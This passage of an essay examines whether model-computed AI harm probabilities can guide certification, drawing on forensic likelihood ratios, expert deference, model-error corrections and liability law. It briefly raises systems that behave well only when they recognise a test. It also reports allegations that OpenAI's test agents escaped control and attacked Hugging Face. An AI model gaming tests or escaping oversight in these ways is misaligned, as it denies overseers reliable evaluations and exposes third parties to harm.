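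In practice the juror doesn't know the error rate and has to learn it from test data. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, imagine a juror called Alice who hears a fingerprint examiner declare an "identification". Alice believes the examiner has some skill, but she doesn't know how much. Averaging over the levels of skill she considers possible, she judges the declaration only four times as probable if the prints match as if they don't. She then learns that examiners in a large study declared an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of matching prints, but in only 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, which raises that ratio from 4 to 358.

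A performance record can change what a verdict means. In a study of cartridge cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 1 percent of comparisons where the same gun had fired both cases, and in about 34 percent where different guns had. On those figures, "inconclusive" is about 33 times as likely when the guns differ, so the answer is evidence for different guns even though it seems to offer no information.

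Lund and Iyer say their method also applies to the output of a computer program. A certifier given the figure "3.0 in a million" would ask how often the machine reports a number that low for safe systems and how often for dangerous ones. Alice could consult thousands of fingerprint comparisons with known answers, but nobody has a collection of AI systems known to cause serious harm at a rate of 1,000 in a million a year.

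The certifier can at least correct for faults it can measure. Suppose the software that logs the tests has a 5 percent chance of recording a bad round as good. A good entry in the log then favours the low theory over the high one by 3.6 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. This raises the harm probability from 3.0 to 3.8 in a million with the developers' prior, and from 12.1 to 16.0 in a million with the certifier's.

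### Two programs and one plastic bag

Courts already receive likelihood ratios from software. DNA-analysis programs compare how well a mixed sample fits the hypothesis that a certain person contributed to it with how well it fits the hypothesis that the person didn't. According to *When algorithms testify*, STRmix and TrueAllele are the most widely used, and human analysts still oversee the important decisions.

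Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analysed the same small sample of DNA from a plastic bag of drugs. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the accused man's DNA wasn't in the sample. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population it used for comparison.

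A gap this large could reverse a juror's opinion. A juror who started at odds of 1,000 to 1 that the man's DNA was on the bag would still believe it was there after hearing STRmix's ratio, at odds of about 42 to 1. After hearing TrueAllele's lowest ratio instead, the same juror would believe it was not there, at odds of 1,200 to 1. The case never reached a jury because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and offered a plea agreement.

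Thompson traced the gap to several differences in the programs' models and settings, including the threshold for noise. A DNA profile consists of peaks at various places on the genome. When there is very little DNA, real peaks can be as small as the background noise, so laboratories usually ignore any peak below a certain height. The laboratory that used STRmix set this threshold at 40 units, which left 24 peaks to analyse. TrueAllele, which models the noise instead, used 210.

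Perlin, Butt and Wilson, in their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper, blame the gap on this difference in data. Perlin works for Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele. They ran STRmix again at other thresholds:

| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Ratio in favour of the man's DNA being absent |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 units | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 units (the laboratory's setting) | 24 | 24 |
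| STRmix, 20 units | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 units | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, no fixed threshold | 210 | 1.2 million or more |

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, agree that different inputs should give different ratios. Their run of STRmix at 25 units gave a ratio of about 125,000. But they reject Thompson's advice to repeat such analyses at several thresholds and report any large differences. A lower threshold lets in both real peaks and false ones, and an analyst can't tell from the ratio which kind has changed it. An analyst who tried several thresholds, several numbers of contributors and both ends of each margin of error could get a dozen ratios and be tempted to pick a convenient one.

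Their worry about picking ratios is a good reason for a laboratory to fix its threshold before it sees the result, but not to keep the other ratios from the court. A juror who knew that STRmix's ratio could range from about 3 to 30 million would be less inclined to treat 24 as the weight of the evidence.

A prior can enter a likelihood ratio through the number of contributors. At 25 units, STRmix's ratio is about 125,000 assuming two people contributed to the mixture and about 20 assuming three did. When Kalafut and colleagues ran the program with both numbers allowed and equally probable in advance, the ratio was about 17,000. A juror who thought three contributors more probable than two would get a lower ratio from the same peaks.

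The bag was an unusually hard sample. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally agree to within a factor of ten on mixtures and to four significant figures on samples from one person. But two programs can agree and both be wrong. Kalafut and colleagues borrow an analogy from Charles Berger, one of Gittelson's coauthors. If two weather forecasters disagree, you learn only that forecasts can differ, but if you know that one has been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, you have a reason to trust the first more. Thompson likewise wants laboratories to test the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

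### Leaving the prior to the reader

Statisticians have proposed several ways to report a result to readers with different priors. The simplest is to publish only the likelihoods. In the three-theory example, the developers would report 0.5 for the low and middle theories and 0.1 for the high theory. Readers could then apply Bayes' theorem themselves, though many wouldn't know how.

James Dickey proposed in the 1970s that a scientific report should show how a whole range of priors would lead to different posteriors. The developers could do this with a table. It keeps their original ratio of ten to one between the low and middle theories, and each reader looks up their own prior for the high theory:

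| Reader's prior for the high theory | Harm probability before the tests, per million | After one good round | After two good rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1% (the developers) | 11.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 51 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 101 | 22.7 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 201 | 48.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 501 | 168 | 39.4 |

The developers could also report the prior for the high theory at which the verdict changes, which is about 4.3 percent after one good round and 18.5 percent after two. Readers then wouldn't need a precise prior. If someone can't decide between 1 and 4 percent, the system passes either way.

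A third option is to report results for a few priors representing different groups of readers. Robert Kass and Joel Greenhouse called this a "community of priors" in 1989. David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar developed the idea for clinical trials, where one prior might represent doctors who doubt a treatment works and another might represent doctors who are enthusiastic about it. A favourable result is more persuasive if it would convince the doubters. For the AI system, a report might give results for the developers, the certifier and a campaign group that puts the high theory at 20 percent. After one good round, the three results would be 3.0, 12.1 and 48.6 in a million. After two, the system would pass under the developers' and certifier's priors but narrowly fail under the campaigners'.

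The certifier's own prior isn't in the table. It gives the high theory 5 percent, but it gives the middle theory more weight than the table does, so the certifier's harm probability after one round is 12.1 in a million rather than 11.4. A larger table could allow for both differences, and with only three theories it would still be manageable.

Disputes over the likelihoods are harder to accommodate. Suppose a reader thinks a system of the high-theory kind would get good results 30 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The harm probability after one good round would then be 7.0 in a million with the developers' prior, and the system would pass only for readers whose prior for the high theory was below about 1.5 percent. Every disputed likelihood adds another dimension to the table. The table also leaves out the theory that the system behaves well only when it can tell that someone is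 testing it, so no row fits a reader who suspects this.

For disagreements like these, Lund and Iyer propose a "lattice of assumptions". The analyst states what counts as a reasonable model, calculates the ratio under many models that meet this standard and reports the range. The analyst then repeats this with looser standards, so readers can see how quickly the range widens. Lund and Iyer warn that no statistician can consider every plausible model, so a reasonable ratio may lie outside even the widest reported range.

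A realistic world model would have too many theories to list each one's prior in a table. The developers could instead group the theories and ask readers for a single prior for "dangerous theories". But the likelihood of such a group depends on the weight of each theory within it, just as the likelihood of "someone else left this stain" depends on the weight given to brothers and strangers. A certifier who entered 5 percent for the group would still be using the developers' opinion about which dangers are most probable.

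## Can a probability that no person holds guide a decision?

The developers' table lets readers start from their own priors, so each reader ends with their own probability of harm. Often, though, a decision-maker receives a single final number. If that number is nobody's degree of belief, the standard theory of rational choice gives no direct reason to act on it.

In Bayesian decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Lindley's 1992 summary of the Bayesian position, which French quotes, addresses the reader as "you" throughout. In it, the probabilities describe quantities whose values you don't know, and the utilities describe what the consequences are worth to you.

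Suppose that a year of running the system is worth 1 unit to the certifier and that serious harm would cost 100,000 units. If p is the probability of serious harm, the expected utility of granting a permit is

1 − 100,000 × p.

This is positive when p is under 10 in a million, so these values reproduce the limit. A permit is worth 0.70 units if p is 3.0 in a million and −0.21 units if p is 12.1 in a million. The theory requires p to be the certifier's own degree of belief. If 3.0 in a million is nobody's degree of belief, it isn't the right p for anyone, however carefully it was computed.

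Rougier and Crucifix (2012) make this objection bluntly in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*. They imagine a risk manager who needs to know how high the water in the Thames Estuary might rise by 2100 and must defend her choices to an auditor. If a scientist answers "according to the recent IPCC report", he doesn't commit himself to the answer, so they think the risk manager should treat it as worthless. They object just as strongly to probabilities qualified by "assuming that the simulator is correct", which they compare to assuming that the US currency is the jam doughnut. If the scientist won't assess the simulator's limitations, the risk manager has little hope of doing so.

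By this standard, a model-relative figure of 3.0 in a million is no use to the certifier as it stands. But Rougier and Crucifix still see a role for calculation. They borrow Savage's distinction between the "small world" in which people calculate and the "grand world" in which they choose. They expect the first to inform the second, but someone still has to get from the calculation to the choice.

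### Adopting a source's number

Deference means setting one's own degree of belief by the number that another source gives. The philosopher Haim Gaifman used it in 1988 to define an expert, as Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, recounts. A source is an expert for someone who would adopt its probability merely on learning what it is:

P(H | the source gives H a probability of x) = x.

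Here P stands for the listener's degrees of belief. The formula requires the source to supply numbers but not to believe them. Roussos's main example is a weather app that reports a 30 percent chance of a hurricane in London. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) counts a person's evidence and the objective chances as experts, although neither has beliefs. A machine that computes harm probabilities could therefore also count as an expert. Once the certifier defers to it, 3.0 in a million is the certifier's own degree of belief, and expected-utility theory applies as usual.

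Whether the certifier should defer to the machine depends on what the machine does better. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes deferring to a source's information from deferring to its judgement, which is how it forms opinions from that information. The philosopher Ned Hall similarly distinguished "database" experts, who know more, from "analyst" experts, who are better at working out what the evidence shows.

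Elga gives an example of each kind of failure. A weather forecaster may have plenty of data but be too drunk to interpret them. Or she may be sober and skilled but unaware that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. In the second case, the listener should adopt the probability that she would give if she knew about the seeding:

P(H | the source has the probabilities P′) = P′(H | X),

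where X is the listener's extra information. Elga calls a source that someone treats in this way a guru.

A certifier that knows about the unrecorded near miss can treat the machine as a guru. The machine's probability of harm given the near miss is 11.0 in a million, so the certifier should adopt that number instead of 3.0. This doesn't work for information that the model can't represent. If the certifier suspects that the system recognises tests, and no theory in the set allows for that, the machine has no suitable conditional probability for the certifier to adopt.

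Deferring to the machine's judgement is riskier than deferring to its records. The machine surely does the arithmetic better than any official, but its response to evidence also depends on a prior that the developers chose. A certifier that defers completely accepts the developers' opinion that the high theory had a 1 percent probability before the tests. A certifier that thinks the probability was 5 percent could combine its own prior with the machine's records and arithmetic, and get 12.1 in a million.

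Elga thinks complete deference is reasonable only in highly idealised cases. If a weather forecaster is confident that it will snow, Elga will expect snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Likewise, a certifier willing to adopt a machine's probability of harm of 3 in a million might suspect a bug if the machine reported 3 in a trillion.

Gaifman's formula also fails when a source doubts its own expertise. Suppose the best available forecaster is only 70 percent sure that she is the best. Someone who supposes that she is the best and adopts all her opinions has to be both certain and only 70 percent sure that she is the best. One popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the source would have if it learned it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak, because people can follow it even with a source they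 know is unreliable, such as one that always gives 80 percent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false.

They propose a test based on decisions instead. A person defers to a source if, for any decision, they would rather use the source's opinions than their own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. People can also defer on only one subject. For example, a certifier may trust the machine about accidents but not about what counts as "serious".

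A certifier with access to two machines might want to adopt a machine's probability when it sees only that one, and a weighted average when it sees both and they differ. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* proves that no consistent set of degrees of belief allows this if the certifier thinks the machines might disagree. After seeing one machine's probability, the certifier would have to expect the other's to equal it on average, and vice versa. Both conditions can hold only if the two probabilities always match.

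### Correcting for a flawed model

A certifier that won't adopt the machine's number can still learn from it. Lund and Iyer would treat the number like any other new information. To do this strictly, the certifier needs a probability for every number the machine might report, under every hypothesis, and Roussos considers that too great a burden for real people.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) offer a simpler correction in *Probing the Improbable*. They say that a report putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. A reader can convert this into an outright probability with the law of total probability, which also linked Sprenger's model-relative probabilities to the actual world. Here the condition is that the argument is sound, rather than that one of the model's theories is true.

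Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The reader's own probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

The law did not help developers who were certain that their model was false. Ord and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as people need. Newtonian mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes. Developers can therefore be certain that none of their theories is exactly true and still think the model is probably adequate.

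Consider a decision-maker who has no quarrel with the developers' prior but sees a 1 percent chance that their model is inadequate, in which case harm would have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The decision-maker's own figure, in cases per million, is

0.99 × 3.0 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 13.

The total of 13 in a million is over the limit of 10. The second term alone is 10 in a million, so the system would not get under the limit even if the model gave a harm probability of zero. The 13 in a million is somebody's degree of belief, unlike the 3.0, because the decision-maker supplied both judgements about the model.

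Other judgements give very different results:

| Chance that the model is inadequate | If harm would then be 100 in a million | If harm would then be 1,000 in a million | If harm would then be 10,000 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 13.0 | 103 |
| 5% | 7.9 | 52.9 | 503 |

The 1 percent can't come from the model, so Ord and colleagues look at how often other scientific work goes wrong. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff also make simple slips, getting the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*,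 roughly 11 percent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues also divide the judgement into parts:

P(argument is sound) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate | theory is adequate) × P(calculation is correct).

In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. The designers understood the relevant physics, but they left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, the theory failed, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. A decision-maker who gave each of the three parts a 0.3 percent chance of failing would put the chance that at least one would fail at about 0.9 percent.

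The 1 percent is still a judgement, because someone has to decide that a model of harm from a new system is about as reliable as a typical scientific paper. The 1 in 1,000 has even less support. Ord and colleagues admit, in discussing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, that people have very little idea how probable a disaster would be if the safety argument failed. In the three-theory example, 1 in 1,000 is the rate under the high theory, so the decision-maker assumes that if the model fails, the system would be as dangerous as the worst case the developers considered.

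When the model's probability of harm is already close to zero, correcting for possible errors can raise it much more than lower it. A flawed model might exaggerate the danger. If the model has a 1 percent chance of being inadequate, and the system would be perfectly safe in that case, the correction lowers the figure by only 0.03 in a million.

The effect is most extreme for very small numbers. A physicist at CERN once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the risk of a black-hole disaster at the collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 work on how courts should handle such estimates, argues that the chance of an error in such a figure is far greater than the figure itself. Experts had already missed a flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider, which ran for five years on that argument. They had overlooked the fact that nobody could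 have observed the Earth's destruction, so the planet's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The corrected analysis still found that the risk was tiny.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities on the grounds that people who have to choose have no alternative. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on. Doing nothing is also a choice, and can be more dangerous. If refusing the new system would keep an older one running with a harm probability of 20 in a million, the new system's 13 in a million is an improvement, even though it exceeds the limit.

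### Does the correction need correcting?

Ord and colleagues concede that their argument might be flawed, but reply that this would make little difference. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that they should correct it to one in a million. The combined probability is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original estimate.

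The reply is less reassuring when the corrected probability is close to a limit. A decision-maker who is only 50 percent confident in the correction, and would otherwise use 3.0 in a million, arrives at about 8 in a million and lets the system run. Above about 70 percent confidence, the same decision-maker would not let it run.

A further doubt changes the result only if it changes the average probability that the model is inadequate, and many doubts don't. If the decision-maker finds a 0.5 percent and a 1.5 percent chance of inadequacy equally plausible, the average is still 1 percent and the result is still 13 in a million. French is right that people could go on forever asking whether each judgement is good enough, but to have a degree of belief in Ramsey's sense, they only need a number they are prepared to act on.

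A second, independent argument can do more than further reflection, because it may hold even if the first fails. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black holes would quickly decay. It then argued that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, in which case black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Finally, it argued that even if both claims were wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars would rule out black holes that could swallow the Earth in a short time.

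If two independent models both gave a probability of 3.0 in a million, and each had a 1 percent chance of being inadequate, both would be inadequate in 1 case in 10,000. The correction would then add about 0.1 in a million instead of 10. But models often share assumptions. If the second model were inadequate in half the cases where the first was, the correction would add 5 in a million, for a total of about 8.

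### Following the number as a policy

An institution can also act on the machine's numbers because decisions based on them tend to turn out well. It then accepts 3.0 in a million as a premise, whatever its officials believe. The best evidence for this policy would be that the machine is well calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 30 percent probability happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for its other numbers. Roussos points out that people who know a source is calibrated can expect its next forecast to be as reliable as its past ones.

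Calibration alone isn't enough to guide a decision. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A poorly calibrated source can also be useful, provided that people know its record. When the language-model forecaster stated a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70 percent of the time. Suppose an office gains 1 unit each time it acts on a correct forecast and loses 4 units each time it acts on a wrong one. If it takes 100 of these forecasts at face value, it expects to gain 65 units but loses 50. Once the office knows the record, it can read 0.93 as 0.70, without anyone there believing the 0.93, and ignore such forecasts when a wrong one would lose it 4 units. It can still act on them when a wrong one would lose it only 1 unit, for a gain of 40 units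 per 100 forecasts.

Very rare harms leave almost no record to check. Suppose the certifier licenses 1,000 similar systems whose failures are independent of each other, and monitors them for ten years:

| Real chance of serious harm per system per year | Expected number of harms in ten years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 in a million | 0.03 | 97% |
| 12.1 in a million | 0.12 | 89% |
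| 1,000 in a million | 10 | 0.005% |

A clean record would be very strong evidence against a rate of 1,000 in a million. But it would favour 3.0 over 12.1 in a million by only about 1.1 to 1, and the permit depends on the difference between those two. If 3.0 is correct, the certifier should expect to wait more than 300 years for the first accident, and by then it would presumably be licensing different systems.

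Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on smaller and more common disasters. Suppose that, under a model, each system has a 1 percent chance of a near miss in a year, and 3 in 10,000 near misses turn into serious harm. The certifier should then see about 10 near misses a year among its 1,000 systems. If it sees 30, something is wrong with the model. Seeing 10 would mean that the 1 percent figure has passed a real test, but the 3 in 10,000 figure would remain almost untested.

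A policy is worth adopting if it does better than the alternatives, even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 systems have the low theory's rate of harm and 10 have the high theory's. A rule based on the machine's number would permit 940 of the safer systems and one of the dangerous ones, while officials using their own judgement would permit 890 safer systems and three dangerous ones. With the same utilities as before, each safer system permitted adds 0.99 units and each dangerous one subtracts 99. The machine's rule is therefore worth about 832 units and the officials' judgement about 584.

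Whoever chooses between these policies is still maximising expected utility with their own degrees of belief. They need an opinion about how many dangerous systems each method lets through, but not about the harm probability of any particular system. This answers the objection for individual decisions, though the certifier still needs a source for the figures of one and three. It could plant known faults in some systems and see whether the machine or the officials detect more of them. However, somebody would already have thought of the planted faults, so the test might overstate how well both methods work.

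Officials also need to know when they may depart from the rule. If they can never overrule the machine, the institution can't use what they alone know, such as the unrecorded near miss, but letting them overrule it whenever they disagree may lose the advantage the institution adopted the rule to get. Elga's distinction suggests a compromise. Officials could add information that the machine lacks and have it calculate again, but they couldn't replace its answer just because they would have weighed the same information differently. Once the near miss is included, officials following the same rule would refuse the system. They would need a separate procedure for suspicions that the model can't represent, such as that the system recognises when it is being tested.

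### When no person sees the number

When a guardrail checks every answer from an AI system, nobody defers to the guardrail's individual harm probabilities or corrects them. The probabilities guide decisions in the sense that they cause the guardrail to release or withhold an answer, much as a thermostat reading turns on the heating. Any justification for acting on them has to come from what the people who chose the policy believe about its overall results.

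Those people have to think about totals, because a limit that looks strict for one decision can be too loose for a policy that applies it a million times. If the guardrail releases a million answers a day with an average harm probability of 3.0 in a million, they should expect about three harmful answers daily. A limit of 10 in a million for each answer would allow that expected number to rise to ten.

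Mistakes in the model also affect all the answers together. Suppose again that the model has a 1 percent chance of being inadequate, and that each released answer would then have a 1,000 in a million chance of causing harm. The expected number of harmful answers is about 13 a day, but there is a 99 percent chance that the actual number will be around three and a 1 percent chance that it will be around 1,000.

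With so many decisions, the designers could find out within a day which of these was true, if the harms were easy to notice and trace back to the answers. For minor harms, they could then build up the record that a certifier of rare accidents lacks. That record would come too late if one harmful answer could cause a disaster, or if the harm took years to appear.

Even a fast record would cover only the answers the guardrail released. When it withholds an answer, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused harm, so a guardrail that is far too cautious can look perfect. Testers could examine a random sample of the withheld answers, but they would have to judge for themselves how likely each one was to cause harm.

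## Who answers for a probability that nobody believes?

Suppose the certifier accepts the developers' figure of 3.0 in a million and permits the system, which causes serious harm eight months later. The injured people will want to know who has to pay and who was at fault. Knowing who believed the figure won't settle either question.

People can be connected with a number without believing it. A sales manager who copies 3.0 in a million into a brochure asserts that figure, perhaps with no opinion about it. The certifier can certify that the system passed while privately putting the risk at 12.1 in a million. A hospital that buys the system relies on a figure it may never have seen. Developers can be legally liable for an accident they thought impossible.

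How much belief matters in law depends on the kind of claim. Fraud depends on what the speaker actually believed, and negligence depends on what a reasonable party in the same position should have foreseen. Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of fault, regardless of what they believed or should have foreseen.

### Stating an opinion one doesn't hold

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. It is less obvious what makes a stated opinion false.

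The US Supreme Court dealt with that question in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under a law that doesn't require proof of intent to deceive.

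Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival has just launched a sharper one, her statement is false, even if she hasn't heard about it. If she says only that she believes her televisions have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she believes it. A stated opinion always asserts at least the fact that the speaker holds it.

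The statement "we believe the yearly chance of serious harm is 3.0 in a million" in a share prospectus would therefore be untrue if the company didn't believe it, but an accident wouldn't make a sincere statement untrue. The Court made an exception for insincere opinions that happen to be correct, but it would be hard to apply here because 3.0 in a million is an average that matches none of the three theories.

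The developers could instead write "our model gives 3.0 in a million", which would assert only the result of a calculation. But Kagan also held that a sincere opinion can mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite. By the same reasoning, an investor who reads 3.0 in a million would probably assume the developers had used everything they knew about the system's test performance.

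A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion. SEC Actions' *Omnicare* quotes a passage of the judgment that requires investors to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge. The near miss left out of the test records looks like such a fact if the company's managers knew about it, because including it raises the figure to 11.0 in a million, above the limit.

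The Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5(b), a major American rule against securities fraud, doesn't cover "pure omissions", as Katten's *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5* explains. A company that publishes a harm probability without the assumptions behind it may therefore take a greater legal risk under that rule than one that publishes no number.

### What a reasonable party should have foreseen

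Sincerity is no defence to negligence. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, but the court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

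In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed a similar standard as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss. Judges rarely have figures to put into the formula, but a harm probability looks like a ready-made P.

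On the earlier values, a year of running the system is worth 1 unit and serious harm is a loss of 100,000. A precaution that would have prevented the accident might have cost 0.5 units a year. With a P of 3.0 in a million, P × L is 0.30 units, so the developers could reasonably do without the precaution. P × L is 1.21 units with the certifier's 12.1 in a million and 1.10 with the near miss included, so on either figure they should have taken the precaution.

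Hand's P therefore resembles the degree of belief of an ideal counterpart rather than the developers' own, although the law requires them only to be reasonable, not to reason perfectly. Unlike Jaynes's robot, a developer can also be at fault for failing to gather evidence, for example by never asking the engineers about near misses.

A developer can also foresee a harm without putting a number on it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general had started investigating after the attack.

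The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

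These are allegations, and the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. The claims still combine what OpenAI knew, what it should have expected and what it told people. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The more of those incidents came before the July attack, the more they support foreseeability, but it isn't clear from the total how many did.

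National law still mostly governs negligence in the European Union. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

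### Paying without being at fault

The EU has a new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

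A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not what the manufacturer believed or how careful it was. Printing "3.0 in a million chance of serious harm" on the box wouldn't protect the developers, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But one accident doesn't automatically prove a defect, since the public may be entitled to expect a very low risk rather than none.

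If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to do so. A guardrail sold to block harmful actions seems to qualify. If one company makes a defective guardrail and another builds it into an AI system, an injured person can claim from both.

One defence depends on what could have been known, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. If researchers had already described systems that behave well only when they recognise a test, developers would have trouble using this defence even if they had never thought of that possibility. Member states may also remove the defence for certain types of product.

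Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damage to private property. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company would need to bring another kind of claim.

Strict liability also gives people a reason to form a belief about the probability of harm. Developers who must pay £1 million if the system causes serious harm have in effect sold the harm ticket, even if they never formed an opinion about its price. An insurer that covers them has to set a premium, and so has to back an opinion with money. The premium isn't a pure degree of belief, because it also covers the insurer's costs and profit. The incentive weakens when the possible loss exceeds what the developers own. A company with £10 million that causes £1 billion of harm can pay only 1 percent of it.

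### Accepting responsibility by signing

The provider of a high-risk AI system must draw up a declaration that the system conforms to the EU's AI Act, and by doing so assumes responsibility for compliance (European Commission, *Article 47*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, the declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility".

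Signing is more like making a promise than reporting a belief. The provider becomes responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, including risk management and human oversight, even if the director who signs has no opinion about the system's harm probability. The signature doesn't guarantee that this probability is right, and it doesn't by itself determine who compensates an injured person.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, and to August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

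The product liability directive makes manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain liable, but not an independent certifier that only inspects. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered the duties of one such certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The German company had approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that made breast implants from industrial silicone. The Court held that an inspector had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left the inspector's liability to patients to national law.

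If courts treated AI certifiers the same way, a certifier that had competently reviewed the developers' justification for 3.0 in a million would have a good defense against a claim. A certifier that had heard about the near miss and done nothing would not, even if both had sincerely believed the figure.

### Using somebody else's model

The developers may have bought their world model from another company. Bank supervisors have long faced this problem, because banks buy models that estimate how likely borrowers are to default. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance.

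Vendors often keep their code, data or methods secret, but the supervisors say the same principles apply to a model the bank buys as to one it builds. A bank should understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance, and should keep comparing its estimates with what happens. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes. The supervisors also recommend naming the people responsible for each stage, and having the model challenged by independent experts with enough standing to force changes.

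All of this guidance is advisory. The supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that estimates the probability of harm.

European insurance law is firmer. Under the EU's Solvency II directive of 2009, an insurer that uses an internal model to calculate how much capital it needs must meet the same requirements whether it built the model or got it from someone else. It must also show that it uses the model widely in running its business, not just to satisfy the supervisor. This resembles checking whether a certifier uses its number for anything besides the certificate, but an insurer can meet the requirement by accepting the model's results as premises, even if none of its managers believes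 they are exactly right.

### The responsibility gap

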